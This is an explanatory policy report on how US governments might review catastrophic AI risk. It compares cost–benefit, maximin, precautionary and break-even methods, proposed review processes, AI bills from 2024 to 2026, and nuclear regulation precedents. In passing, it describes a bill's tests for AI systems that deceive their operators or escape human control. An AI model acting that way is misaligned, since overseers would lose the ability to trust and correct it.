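The sceptics reply that a number extracted in this way may mean nothing. The philosopher Jon Elster points out that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule say that biases in human judgement leave such figures without "any credible epistemic warrant". Shulman and Thornley mention some evidence of this from an earlier survey, in which machine learning researchers gave implausibly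 different answers about AI when the questions changed only slightly. Phillips-Robins answers that officials should try to make better estimates, since the same biases affect any rule of thumb used instead.

Friedman's argument doesn't fully support Phillips-Robins's conclusion, because a choice reveals only whether someone's probability is above or below a threshold. A government that rejects a safety programme acts as if the programme would reduce the risk by less than the amount needed to justify its cost. It need not have a view on whether the true reduction is half that amount or a millionth of it. The betting argument has a similar gap, since people can avoid a guaranteed loss without settling on a single price. They might buy the ticket below 10 cents, sell it above 40 cents and refuse to trade at any price in between.

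But the sceptics give officials very little guidance. Gersen and Vermeule conclude that, under this kind of uncertainty, choosing the option with the best possible outcome is just as rational as choosing the one with the least bad worst outcome. On that view, a government's decision to ban frontier models would be no more or less reasonable than a decision to promote them without limit.

### Rules that need less than a probability

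Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It ignores probabilities, which can lead to bad decisions. In an example from Phillips-Robins, a new heart drug would probably save thousands of lives, but experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. A regulator following maximin would have to reject the drug.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran OIRA under President Obama, also thinks maximin is generally a bad rule for regulators. In *Maximin* (2020) he describes four conditions under which it may be attractive:

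- The worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable.
- They are improbable but so bad that their expected cost still justifies preventing them.
- The distribution has a fat tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Under the first two conditions, ordinary cost–benefit analysis may recommend the same precaution, so maximin adds little. Maximin matters more under the other two, but Sunstein warns against using it there when prevention is very expensive or means giving up very large gains. For AI, this warning applies more to a permanent ban on advanced models, which could sacrifice medical advances that would save millions of lives, than to a temporary limit on one dangerous capability, which might have little downside.

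The precautionary principle has mild and strict forms. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use a mild one, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse delay when harm may be irreversible. They consider this a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life to conclude that states already have a duty to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is.

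Phillips-Robins objects that the precautionary principle gives officials little guidance beyond "Do something!" AI might help to cure terrible diseases or it might destroy humanity, so both building it and refusing to build it carry grave risks. Every policy against pandemics leaves some chance of the worst case, so officials cannot choose among them by a rule of avoiding the worst case. Some supporters would apply the principle only to threats above a certain level of plausibility, but setting that level requires a probability, and an official who has one could do a cost–benefit analysis.

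His objection is strongest against strict forms of the principle. The version that Druzin and colleagues use only rules out lack of proof as an excuse for doing nothing. That could help a campaigner whose government insists on proof before it acts, but the government couldn't use it to decide whether to spend $1 billion or $100 billion.

A government can also set the greatest risk it will tolerate and require developers to stay below it, as nuclear regulators do with numerical safety goals for reactors. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces such limits to the first risk analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War, and notes that governments have yet to agree on any for AI. It calls for public deliberation on how much harm to human life is acceptable. A fixed limit avoids putting a price on life and is visible to everyone, but someone has to estimate whether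 a model's risk exceeds it. A developer just below the limit may also have no reason to make a cheap improvement, and one just above it must comply at any cost.

Some proposals try to avoid the problem by choosing measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) makes this one of five tests for measures to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Each measure must impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if such automation and its risks prove unlikely. Better government monitoring of AI research could qualify. The test is useful for deciding what to do first, but it excludes any expensive precaution that is worthwhile only if the danger is real.

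### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis calculates how much a measure would have to reduce a risk to justify its cost. Officials then judge whether a reduction of that size is believable. This suits the disagreement over deep uncertainty fairly well, because officials need to decide only whether the true reduction is above or below the break-even figure.

In October 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of AI risk along these lines by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. They asked under what conditions the benefits of preventing, limiting and responding to AI incidents would justify the costs. They based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more.

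Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects frequent AI incidents that fall well short of a national catastrophe but could together cancel out much of AI's economic benefit. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. Companies are now adding AI agents to many such systems. A country that recovers quickly from these incidents might do better than one that develops the most advanced AI first.

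Frequent incidents would make the break-even question easier to answer. If AI accidents costing $1 billion each happened ten times a year, a $1 billion annual programme would pay for itself by preventing one in ten, and officials could soon check whether it had. They would not have to estimate the chance of extinction. But a programme good at restoring hospital computers might do nothing against an AI system that people could no longer control, so evidence from smaller accidents can justify only some of the precautions a review might consider.

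### One programme under each rule

Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a programme to prevent people from using AI to make a pathogen that would kill 10 million people. At $13 million per statistical life, a round figure somewhat above the Department of Transportation's $11.8 million for 2021, the deaths would be a $130 trillion loss. The programme breaks even if it cuts the probability of the attack by 1 in 13,000.

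Cost–benefit analysis requires an actual estimate of the chance of an attack. If that chance is 1 in 500 and the programme removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by 1 in 5,000, which is worth $26 billion, and the programme passes. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the same proportional cut is worth $2.6 billion and the programme fails. Two experts who agree on how well the programme works could therefore disagree about whether to fund it because one thinks an attack is ten times as likely as the other does.

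Surprisingly, on a strict reading of maximin, the government should not fund the programme. The worst outcome with or without the programme is an attack that kills 10 million people, and funding the programme would also leave the government $10 billion poorer. Maximin would favour the programme only if the programme made the attack impossible or less deadly, and few precautions against the misuse of AI could be guaranteed to make an attack impossible.

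Under the mild precautionary principle, the government could not refuse to act merely because the probability is uncertain. But a $1 billion programme and a $50 billion one might satisfy it equally well.

With a fixed limit, the answer depends on how large the risk already is. Suppose the government will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack. If the present chance is 1 in 500, the programme lowers it only to about 1 in 556, so the government has to do much more. If the present chance is 1 in 50,000, the government need not do anything, even if some effective precaution would cost almost nothing.

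Whether the programme counts as low-regret depends on its other benefits. If it also produced $6 billion in benefits by improving hospitals' defences against ordinary epidemics, the reduction in AI risk would have to justify only the remaining $4 billion, and the required reduction would fall to 1 in 32,500. Without such benefits, $10 billion would probably be too much to count as low-regret.

Reviewers can use break-even analysis to ask the most useful question here, which is whether the programme could plausibly prevent the attack in at least one of 13,000 possible futures. They could ask how an attacker would get a model, which steps the programme would block and how often. But the 1 in 13,000 figure depends on two choices that have nothing to do with AI. It assumes that the attack would happen soon and that a death abroad counts as much as one in the United States. If the victims were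 spread evenly across the world, about 4% of them, or 400,000, would be American.

| Deaths counted | When the attack happens | Present value of the loss | Cut in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Now | $130 trillion | 1 in 13,000 |
| Everyone | In 50 years, at 3% | $30 trillion | 1 in 3,000 |
| Everyone | In 50 years, at 7% | $4.4 trillion | 1 in 440 |
| Americans only | Now | $5.2 trillion | 1 in 520 |
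| Americans only | In 50 years, at 7% | $180 billion | 1 in 18 |

In the last row, the programme would have to cut the probability of an attack by more than five percentage points, which is impossible if that probability is only 1 in 500. The reinstated Circular A-4 keeps the 7% rate and directs agencies to focus on effects on Americans, which pushes their analyses towards the lower rows. A review board bound by that guidance could therefore reject a programme that it would otherwise approve, even if its estimate of the danger from AI were the same.

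## What review processes have been proposed?

Livermore's Catastrophic Risk Review would begin with an executive order, so a president could start it without Congress. OIRA would coordinate the work and supply some staff. A group of officials from across the government would add expertise in fields such as pathogens or software, and their involvement should make their agencies more willing to act on the results. *Catastrophic Risk Review* also calls for at least one round of public comment, in which outsiders could point out risks that officials had missed and suggest responses.

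The first review would be the largest, because Livermore thinks past neglect has left a backlog. After that, OIRA would run a smaller, regular process to check existing measures and look for new risks. The review could produce:

- new actions by executive agencies, including rules
- recommendations to Congress for laws or funding
- research, through National Science Foundation grants or expert assessments by the National Academies
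- changes to the methods of cost–benefit analysis

Suppose a virologist warns during the comment period that AI models can now guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. OIRA could ask the interagency group which departments have relevant powers. It could then compare the costs and benefits of testing models before release with those of making DNA suppliers screen their orders. If no department had clear authority to require the tests, OIRA could recommend a new law in its annual report to Congress, but Congress would decide whether to pass it.

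Livermore keeps cost–benefit analysis as the test, mainly for institutional reasons. OIRA is used to looking for the greatest net benefits, and a review based on the precautionary principle might appear to exceed the office's remit. He fears that such a review would meet objections similar to those raised against the orders from Trump's first term that barred new net costs and required two repeals for each new rule. Critics called those orders irrational because they ignored benefits.

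This argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now. OIRA now administers the ten-for-one order, which also ignores benefits, so it can evidently apply a different test when a president tells it to. But Livermore wants a process that presidents of both parties would keep, and cost–benefit analysis has survived changes of government better than any precautionary test has.

### Prompt letters and the regulatory lookback

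Livermore relies on two occasions when OIRA took the initiative. John Graham, who headed the office under President George W. Bush, sent agencies public requests for action known as prompt letters. OIRA sent a dozen during Bush's presidency. It used one to ask the highway safety agency to examine rules on off-centre car collisions, another to ask the workplace safety agency to study the benefits of requiring defibrillators at work, and a third to urge agencies to reconsider several dozen existing rules that it thought too costly.

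Livermore thinks the most successful letter may have been one asking the Food and Drug Administration to "move forward" with trans fat labels on food. That wording suggests the agency was already considering labels, so OIRA may have sped up the rule without originating it.

The regulatory lookback was a larger effort, in which President Obama ordered agencies midway through his first term to search their existing rules for any that they should change, expand or repeal. OIRA, then under Cass Sunstein, told them how to do it. Agencies had deadlines for publishing preliminary plans, collecting comments and issuing final plans. They eventually identified several hundred initiatives that were expected to produce billions of dollars in net savings.

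Livermore believes both efforts probably produced or hastened some worthwhile reforms. He also accepts that nobody can tell whether the efforts were a good use of agencies' time, because the staff who answered OIRA's requests might otherwise have done more valuable work. Politics also influenced both efforts. Bush's officials wanted to avoid looking hostile to regulation, and Obama's wanted to rebut complaints that they regulated too much.

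These precedents show that OIRA can prompt agencies to act, but they are weaker evidence that it could find neglected catastrophic risks. OIRA sent its letters about cars, defibrillators and food labels to agencies already responsible for those subjects, and in the lookback, agencies worked from a list of existing rules. A review of AI risks would have to look for dangers that no rule covers, and OIRA might have no obvious agency to write to. Success would also be harder to measure. Researchers can compare how much trans fat people eat before and after labelling, but ten years without an AI disaster could mean either that the review had worked or that the danger had been small.

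Livermore wants a presidential order that covers the whole government, partly because officials could dismiss the letters as Graham's personal views.

### Annual risk plans

Phillips-Robins would have agencies search for catastrophic risks themselves. He drafted language for an executive order under which each agency with relevant risks would send OIRA a Catastrophic and Existential Risk Plan every year. The plan would give experts' estimates of how likely and how severe each threat is, explain how uncertain those estimates are, and propose responses, which could include new rules or requests to Congress. Separate non-binding principles would encourage agencies to keep a register of risks and not to ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary cutoff.

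The plans would cover activities that regulatory review never examines. Phillips-Robins cites funding conditions for pathogen research and safety procedures for nuclear weapons. Posner's example of particle accelerators also fits. Some scientists suggested that a collision might create a "strangelet", a cluster of particles that could collapse the Earth into an extremely dense sphere. The chance was minuscule, but OIRA might never see an analysis of the danger, because a government can fund an accelerator without issuing a regulation. Under Phillips-Robins's order, a department that funded accelerators would have to consider whether the risk belonged in its annual plan.

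Phillips-Robins expects the plans to work mainly through publicity. Officials who must explain themselves in writing may think more carefully, and members of Congress could question them about what they had left undone. But he says Clinton's order already requires annual meetings on priorities and advance notice of agencies' plans, and these requirements seem to have little practical effect, so agencies could treat a risk plan as another routine form. Published probabilities would at least let outsiders ask why an estimate had or hadn't changed.

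The larger gap is that the annual plans could omit a risk that no agency considers its responsibility, such as loss of control of an AI system. Livermore's interagency group could assign such a risk to an agency, so the two proposals might work better together, with the annual plans providing material for the central review.

Phillips-Robins also proposed an amendment to Circular A-4, which would apply once an agency had drafted a rule. It would require the written reasoning he wants alongside the numbers. It also distinguishes rules meant to reduce a catastrophic risk from rules that might affect one unintentionally. For example, a rule to speed up data centre construction might have purely economic aims but also help developers train more dangerous models.

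OMB's 2023 draft revision of Circular A-4 included a footnote encouraging analysts to consider whether a rule involving catastrophic risk could impose costs on future generations. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, welcomed the footnote and also asked OMB to set a minimum period for every analysis to cover and to make clear that "likely" effects include very improbable catastrophes. They wanted OIRA to treat as significant any rule that might raise or lower a catastrophic risk, even if the rule cost very little.

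Like the 2003 circular, the 2023 revision went through public comment, but Trump ordered it revoked about 14 months after OMB issued it. This also counts against Livermore's argument that public comment gives a document legitimacy, which he supports by citing the 2003 circular's long influence.

### Extra weight on the worst cases

In a 2024 article in the *Washington University Law Review*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt proposed five principles for "algorithmic preparedness". They describe how governments should regulate AI but would not create a new office or procedure.

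The first is that regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harm. Kolt acknowledges David Collingridge's point that people can't foresee a technology's effects early in its life, and that by the time they can, the technology is often too entrenched to control easily. To address this, Kolt proposes giving officials better information through government testing, compulsory disclosure by developers, and protection and rewards for whistleblowers.

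Kolt proposes that governments use a mix of measures that are unlikely to fail together, such as requiring chip suppliers to vet their customers and having competing private auditors check developers. Oversight should also be able to grow with the technology, which Kolt thinks will require automated tools because human reviewers are too slow and expensive.

His fourth principle is that regulators should experiment. They could reward people who find flaws in high-risk systems, randomly assign groups different rewards, and plant flaws to see whether anyone finds them. These experiments would produce the kind of evidence that prompt letters and the lookback lack. They could show whether a scheme finds known types of flaw, but not whether it would find one that nobody had thought of.

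The fifth principle departs furthest from Livermore because it would change the cost–benefit test to give more weight to worst-case outcomes. Kolt doesn't specify how much more. In the earlier example of a $10 billion programme against AI-assisted pathogens, a one-tenth cut in a 1 in 5,000 chance of attack was worth $2.6 billion, so the programme failed the test. It would still fail if officials counted the deaths three times, for a benefit of $7.8 billion, but would pass if they counted them four times, for a benefit of $10.4 billion. Analysts could therefore choose a weight that gave the answer they wanted, unless someone fixed it in advance.

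Kolt defends the principle partly by citing Sunstein's support for maximin when nobody can assign probabilities. But maximin doesn't use the probabilities that a weighted cost–benefit analysis needs, so a review board would have to know which method it was supposed to use.

### Bills to control AI releases

Unlike these proposals, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill from Mitt Romney and four other senators, would have given a reviewer the power to stop a company from releasing a model. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and authorised $50 million for it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations if they were general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

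Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to run a test designed by the office and report the results. The office could then open a review, to be finished within 90 days. If the office found that the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, it could prohibit the release. It would have had to explain its decision, and the developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have faced up to ten years in prison.

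The office would have measured a model's danger against a baseline of what a person could do without any frontier model. If a novice could complete half the steps towards a pathogen using textbooks and a search engine, only the help beyond that would count against the model. Because this baseline excludes help from other frontier models, Anthropic's defence in the Fable 5 dispute, that rival models could already do the same things, would have carried little weight.

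The bill would also have barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk, which would have excluded loss of control unless it led to one of the listed threats. But it would have required a study every two years of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" from advanced AI, the part closest to Livermore's search for neglected dangers. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*.

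Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took almost the opposite approach in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Energy Department would test models above the same computing threshold for a much wider range of dangers, including loss of control and attempts by an AI system to deceive its operators. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

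However, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet in the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if it did very badly. The programme would mainly produce evidence for Congress. Within 360 days the department would recommend a permanent system of oversight, and it would update that recommendation every year until the programme expired after seven years. The options it proposed could include nationalisation if AI systems seemed likely to surpass human abilities. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 as the latest action.

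The two bills also differ in what triggers a review. Under the 2024 bill, the office could review a model only when its developer planned to give outsiders access, so a company could have run a dangerous model internally for months without a review. The 2025 bill would require developers to take part in its testing programme as soon as they take steps to begin a training run, whether or not they plan to release the model. Neither bill would automatically trigger a review of harm from many smaller models working together.

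### The 2026 bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, explicitly covers internal use. It would require the largest developers to hire independent organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill's threshold for catastrophe is much lower than Phillips-Robins's threshold of tens of millions of deaths: a single incident would qualify if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

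The bill treats a developer's precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. This cost–benefit test could allow some very large risks. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling the attack on 10 million people from the earlier example. The expected loss would be $13 billion, so the model would pass, even if a $100 million safeguard could halve the risk. An ordinary cost–benefit analysis would favour the safeguard because it would prevent $6.5 billion in expected losses. But the bill compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, so it allows more useful models to pose greater risks.

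A different test would apply in emergencies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A licensed assessor who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could go to court, and could also demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

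This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If that rule had applied in June 2026 and the government had relied on those grounds, Commerce could not have used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline. The government might still have acted with very little notice, but it would have had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order.

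Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would give the government time to examine a model but no power to reject it. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to the model at least 21 days before release, and operators of critical infrastructure could test it against their own systems. The agency would then offer guidance that developers could ignore. An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board of officials and outside experts would work out which capabilities pose a serious risk and periodically reconsider its methods. The board could look for new dangers, but the bill gives it no power to order precautions.

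Other proposals rely less on review. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, as WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A ban would remove the need to weigh each system's costs and benefits, though officials would still have to decide which systems it covered. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

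Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a possible December floor vote on a combined AI package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will expire and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their plans for AI as still unclear.

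The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What starts a review | Test | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore's Catastrophic Risk Review | A presidential order, then regular updates | Net benefits | No new legal powers; agencies act under existing law |
| Phillips-Robins's annual plans | A yearly deadline for each agency with relevant risks | Net benefits, with a written case | Reports from agencies |
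| Kolt's five principles | No set trigger; continuous monitoring | Cost–benefit analysis with extra weight on worst cases | Nothing directly |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | A developer's notice that it plans to release a model | Whether the developer has sufficiently reduced the listed risks | Tests before release; a ban on release |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Development of a model above the computing threshold, including steps to begin training | No pass mark | Participation in testing; disclosure of code, data and weights |
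| FRONTIER Act (2026): assessments | Continuing duty on the largest developers | Model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk | Independent assessment and access to records |
| FRONTIER Act (2026): emergency orders | An assessor's referral or the Commerce Secretary's own finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | Temporary limits on development, release or internal use |
| Warner's Secure AI Development Act (2026) | A planned release, at least 21 days ahead | No pass mark | Access for the National Security Agency; registration |

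## How do nuclear regulators examine accidents that have never happened?

The AI proposals are mostly untried, but American nuclear regulators have spent about 70 years studying disasters that had not yet happened. They also apply a cost–benefit test to many of the precautions they consider, so nuclear safety is the clearest example of a system that uses both catastrophe review and cost–benefit analysis.

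The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. It has up to five commissioners, appointed by the president, and a technical staff that advises them. Congress created the NRC in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

### Design-basis accidents

Early regulators listed severe but believable accidents, called design-basis accidents, without calculating the chance of a disaster. Designers had to show that a plant would survive each accident on the list. For example, a designer might have to assume that a main cooling pipe suddenly broke and show that emergency cooling would keep the fuel from melting. Regulators also wanted several different barriers, an approach called defence in depth, so that a containment building would hold the radioactive material if the cooling failed.

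A designer can work through such a list without estimating any probabilities. But the list gives nobody a reason to study an accident that isn't on it, and the AEC struggled to say anything useful about worse accidents. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian (Wellock, 2021), describes a 1957 government study that found a meltdown with failed containment could kill 3,400 people. The AEC polled experts and put the odds at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody knew the true figure. It tried again in the mid-1960s but didn't publish the results. One contractor estimated a major accident every 500 reactor-years, while another method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion.

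The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could avoid asking how likely a meltdown was as long as it believed that containment would hold whatever else went wrong. In 1966 experts realised that the molten core of a large new reactor might break through the containment too. The AEC then had to argue that meltdowns were too rare to worry about, and for that it needed a believable estimate of their probability.

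### A small event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Analysts draw an event tree, which starts with a mishap and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. To find the probability at each branch, they can use a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure, such as a pump that doesn't start, to its possible causes.

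Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor has a small pipe leak once in 100 years. Either of two emergency pumps can replace the lost water, and each fails 1 time in 100. If both fail, the fuel melts, and the containment then fails 1 time in 10. The tree has four branches:

| After the leak | Calculation | Frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A works | 0.01 × 0.99 | 1 in 101 reactor-years | No damage |
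| A fails, pump B works | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 1 in 10,100 | No damage |
| Both fail, containment holds | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 1 in 1.1 million | Fuel melts, little escapes |
| Both fail, containment fails | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | Large release |

The last two rows add up to one meltdown per million reactor-years. That figure is right only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flood that cuts the power to both. Each pump still fails 1 time in 100, but both pumps now fail at once about 1 time in 925 instead of 1 in 10,000. Meltdowns become nearly 11 times as frequent, at about one in 92,500 reactor-years.

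Adding more pumps hardly helps if the same flood would disable them all. A third pump would make a meltdown 100 times less likely if all failures were independent, but because a flood could disable all three, its frequency falls only to about one in 100,000.

In 1969, engineers disagreed about how often a reactor would fail to shut down when it needed to. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, estimated about 1 failure in 1,000 attempts. Each plant had to shut down in response to such an event about once a year, so a fleet of 1,000 reactors could expect one failed shutdown every year. General Electric, which built reactors, put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Epler had allowed for the possibility that a single cause, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, could disable several parts at once. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays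 at a West German reactor. Other experts' estimates were much closer to Epler's, ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor, to produce the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. Nearly 60 experts worked on it. Wellock says the agency's leaders hoped the study would reassure the public, and that they fully approved it only after Rasmussen gave a rough early estimate that the chance of a meltdown seriously harming people's health was one in a million.

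The draft of August 1974 put the overall chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year and predicted that most meltdowns would do limited harm outside the plant. It attributed most of the risk to small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, and comparatively little to the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on.

The final report drew fierce criticism when it came out in 1975. Its executive summary compared reactor accidents with plane crashes and other well-measured dangers, as if the reactor figures were equally reliable. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, an outside panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The commissioners accepted the panel's findings in early 1979 and told staff to use the technique cautiously.

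Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a small leak, its operators misread what was happening, and much of the core melted. The study had named both small leaks and operator error as major causes of meltdowns, and its ranking of causes proved more useful than its headline probability. A catastrophe review can therefore identify the right danger and still fail to prevent it, if its sponsors use it for publicity and its critics discredit all of it because of its weakest numbers.

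### An independent committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of up to 15 part-time experts, gives the commissioners a second opinion on their staff's safety work. Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, trace its legal status to a 1956 dispute, when it was an internal body of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The committee reported that it lacked the information to judge whether a proposed sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan could run safely, but the AEC issued a conditional construction permit anyway. In 1957, Congress responded by requiring the committee to review every application for a commercial reactor and to publish its reports. The Michigan reactor, Fermi 1, had a partial fuel meltdown in 1966.

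The committee can't veto a licence. If it recommends a change, NRC staff must either make the change or explain publicly why not, and the commissioners settle any disagreement. In 1959 the committee objected to the weak containment planned for an unusual reactor at Piqua, Ohio, and the applicant agreed to strengthen it. In 1966 it warned that regulators had neglected emergency planning, and that warning eventually led to minimum requirements for every plant.

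Bowen and colleagues found that the committee's reviews took up roughly 3% to 11% of the time needed to license a new reactor. The committee cost $5.4 million to run in fiscal year 2023, not counting the time that NRC staff and applicants spent responding to it. That year it reported that the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85% of its recommendations in full and the rest in part. A high acceptance rate might only mean that the committee asked for things the staff were happy to do. Also, one of the study's three authors is a former NRC chairman. But the early cases are good evidence that outsiders with a right to see the plans can catch problems before anyone builds the plant.

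### Safety goals and the backfit rule

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission's recommendations led the NRC to say how safe reactors should be. Its 1986 policy statement set two qualitative goals. People who live near a plant should bear no significant extra risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be no greater than the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity.

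The NRC also uses a benchmark for how often a reactor's core is damaged. Kadak (2008), in a lecture at MIT, gives it as less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met it would average one such accident a century. The benchmark ranks below the two goals. Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, called it a "subsidiary objective" when NRC staff were considering whether to promote it. The goals aren't binding either, but Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, says they shaped the guidelines that staff use to judge new requirements.

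Those guidelines matter most for plants that already have a licence. Under the backfit rule, the NRC can impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if it would substantially increase safety and the improvement justifies the cost. There is an important exception for anything a plant needs for "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC must require whatever it costs. (Another exception covers changes that bring a plant into line with rules it should already be following.)

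The NRC therefore requires a minimum level of safety regardless of cost, and applies a cost–benefit test to improvements beyond it. The commissioners decide case by case what adequate protection requires, without a numerical threshold, and their decision can matter more than any later cost–benefit calculation.

### Fukushima and the filtered vents

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. As in the pump example, a flood disabled equipment that was supposed to provide a backup.

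An NRC task force made 12 main recommendations that July. It called the existing rules for accidents beyond the design basis a patchwork and wanted a more coherent system. On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders to American plants. They covered portable equipment to keep reactors cool without normal power, better instruments for the pools that hold used fuel, and reliable vents for boiling-water reactors with two older containment designs, Mark I and Mark II.

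These containments are small, so steam and hydrogen can build up quickly in an accident, and operators may have to release gas to keep the containment from bursting. The commissioners treated the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so the vents didn't have to pass the cost test. They did not decide whether the vents should also work after fuel had melted, or whether they should have filters to catch the radioactive material that would then escape with the gas. NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* records that the commissioners told staff to prepare backfit analyses for those additions.

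NRC staff recommended filters for containment vents in November 2012. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* quotes their reasoning. The benefits they could quantify did not exceed the costs, but they thought filters were justified once they considered "qualitative factors", such as the importance of containment to defence in depth.

An example with invented figures shows why the result depended so heavily on opinion. Suppose a filter costs $15 million, the plant will run for another 25 years, and the filter would prevent $8 billion of harm in a meltdown. Ignoring discounting, the filter breaks even if meltdowns happen once in about 13,300 reactor-years. Its expected benefit is $20 million at the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000, enough to justify the cost, but only $4 million at 1 in 50,000, which is too little.

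The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards disagreed with the staff. Like the industry, it preferred to set a performance standard and let each plant decide how to meet it, with or without a filter. *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents* (Kearney, 2012) reports that the staff thought this approach would work but take too long. Pilgrim Watch, a campaign group near a Massachusetts reactor, dismissed the approach as doing nothing for now.

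The commissioners decided on 19 March 2013 not to order filters. Beyond Nuclear, another campaign group, counted the vote as 4–1. It said Chairwoman Allison Macfarlane wanted an immediate order, three commissioners wanted to pursue filtering through a slower rulemaking, and Kristine Svinicki opposed the order. Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013) reported the vote as 3–2. The tallies probably differ because a commissioner could support filters in principle but vote against ordering them immediately.

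Svinicki had argued a year earlier that a plant in the United States would never need a filter, because too many things would have to go wrong first. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* that the same things have to go wrong before a plant needs a vent, and that she and all her colleagues had voted to require vents. The reply is only partly convincing, because operators may open a vent before any fuel melts, to help prevent a meltdown, and a filter adds little at that stage. But it is a good answer to anyone who wants vents that work after a meltdown and thinks a meltdown is too unlikely to justify filters.

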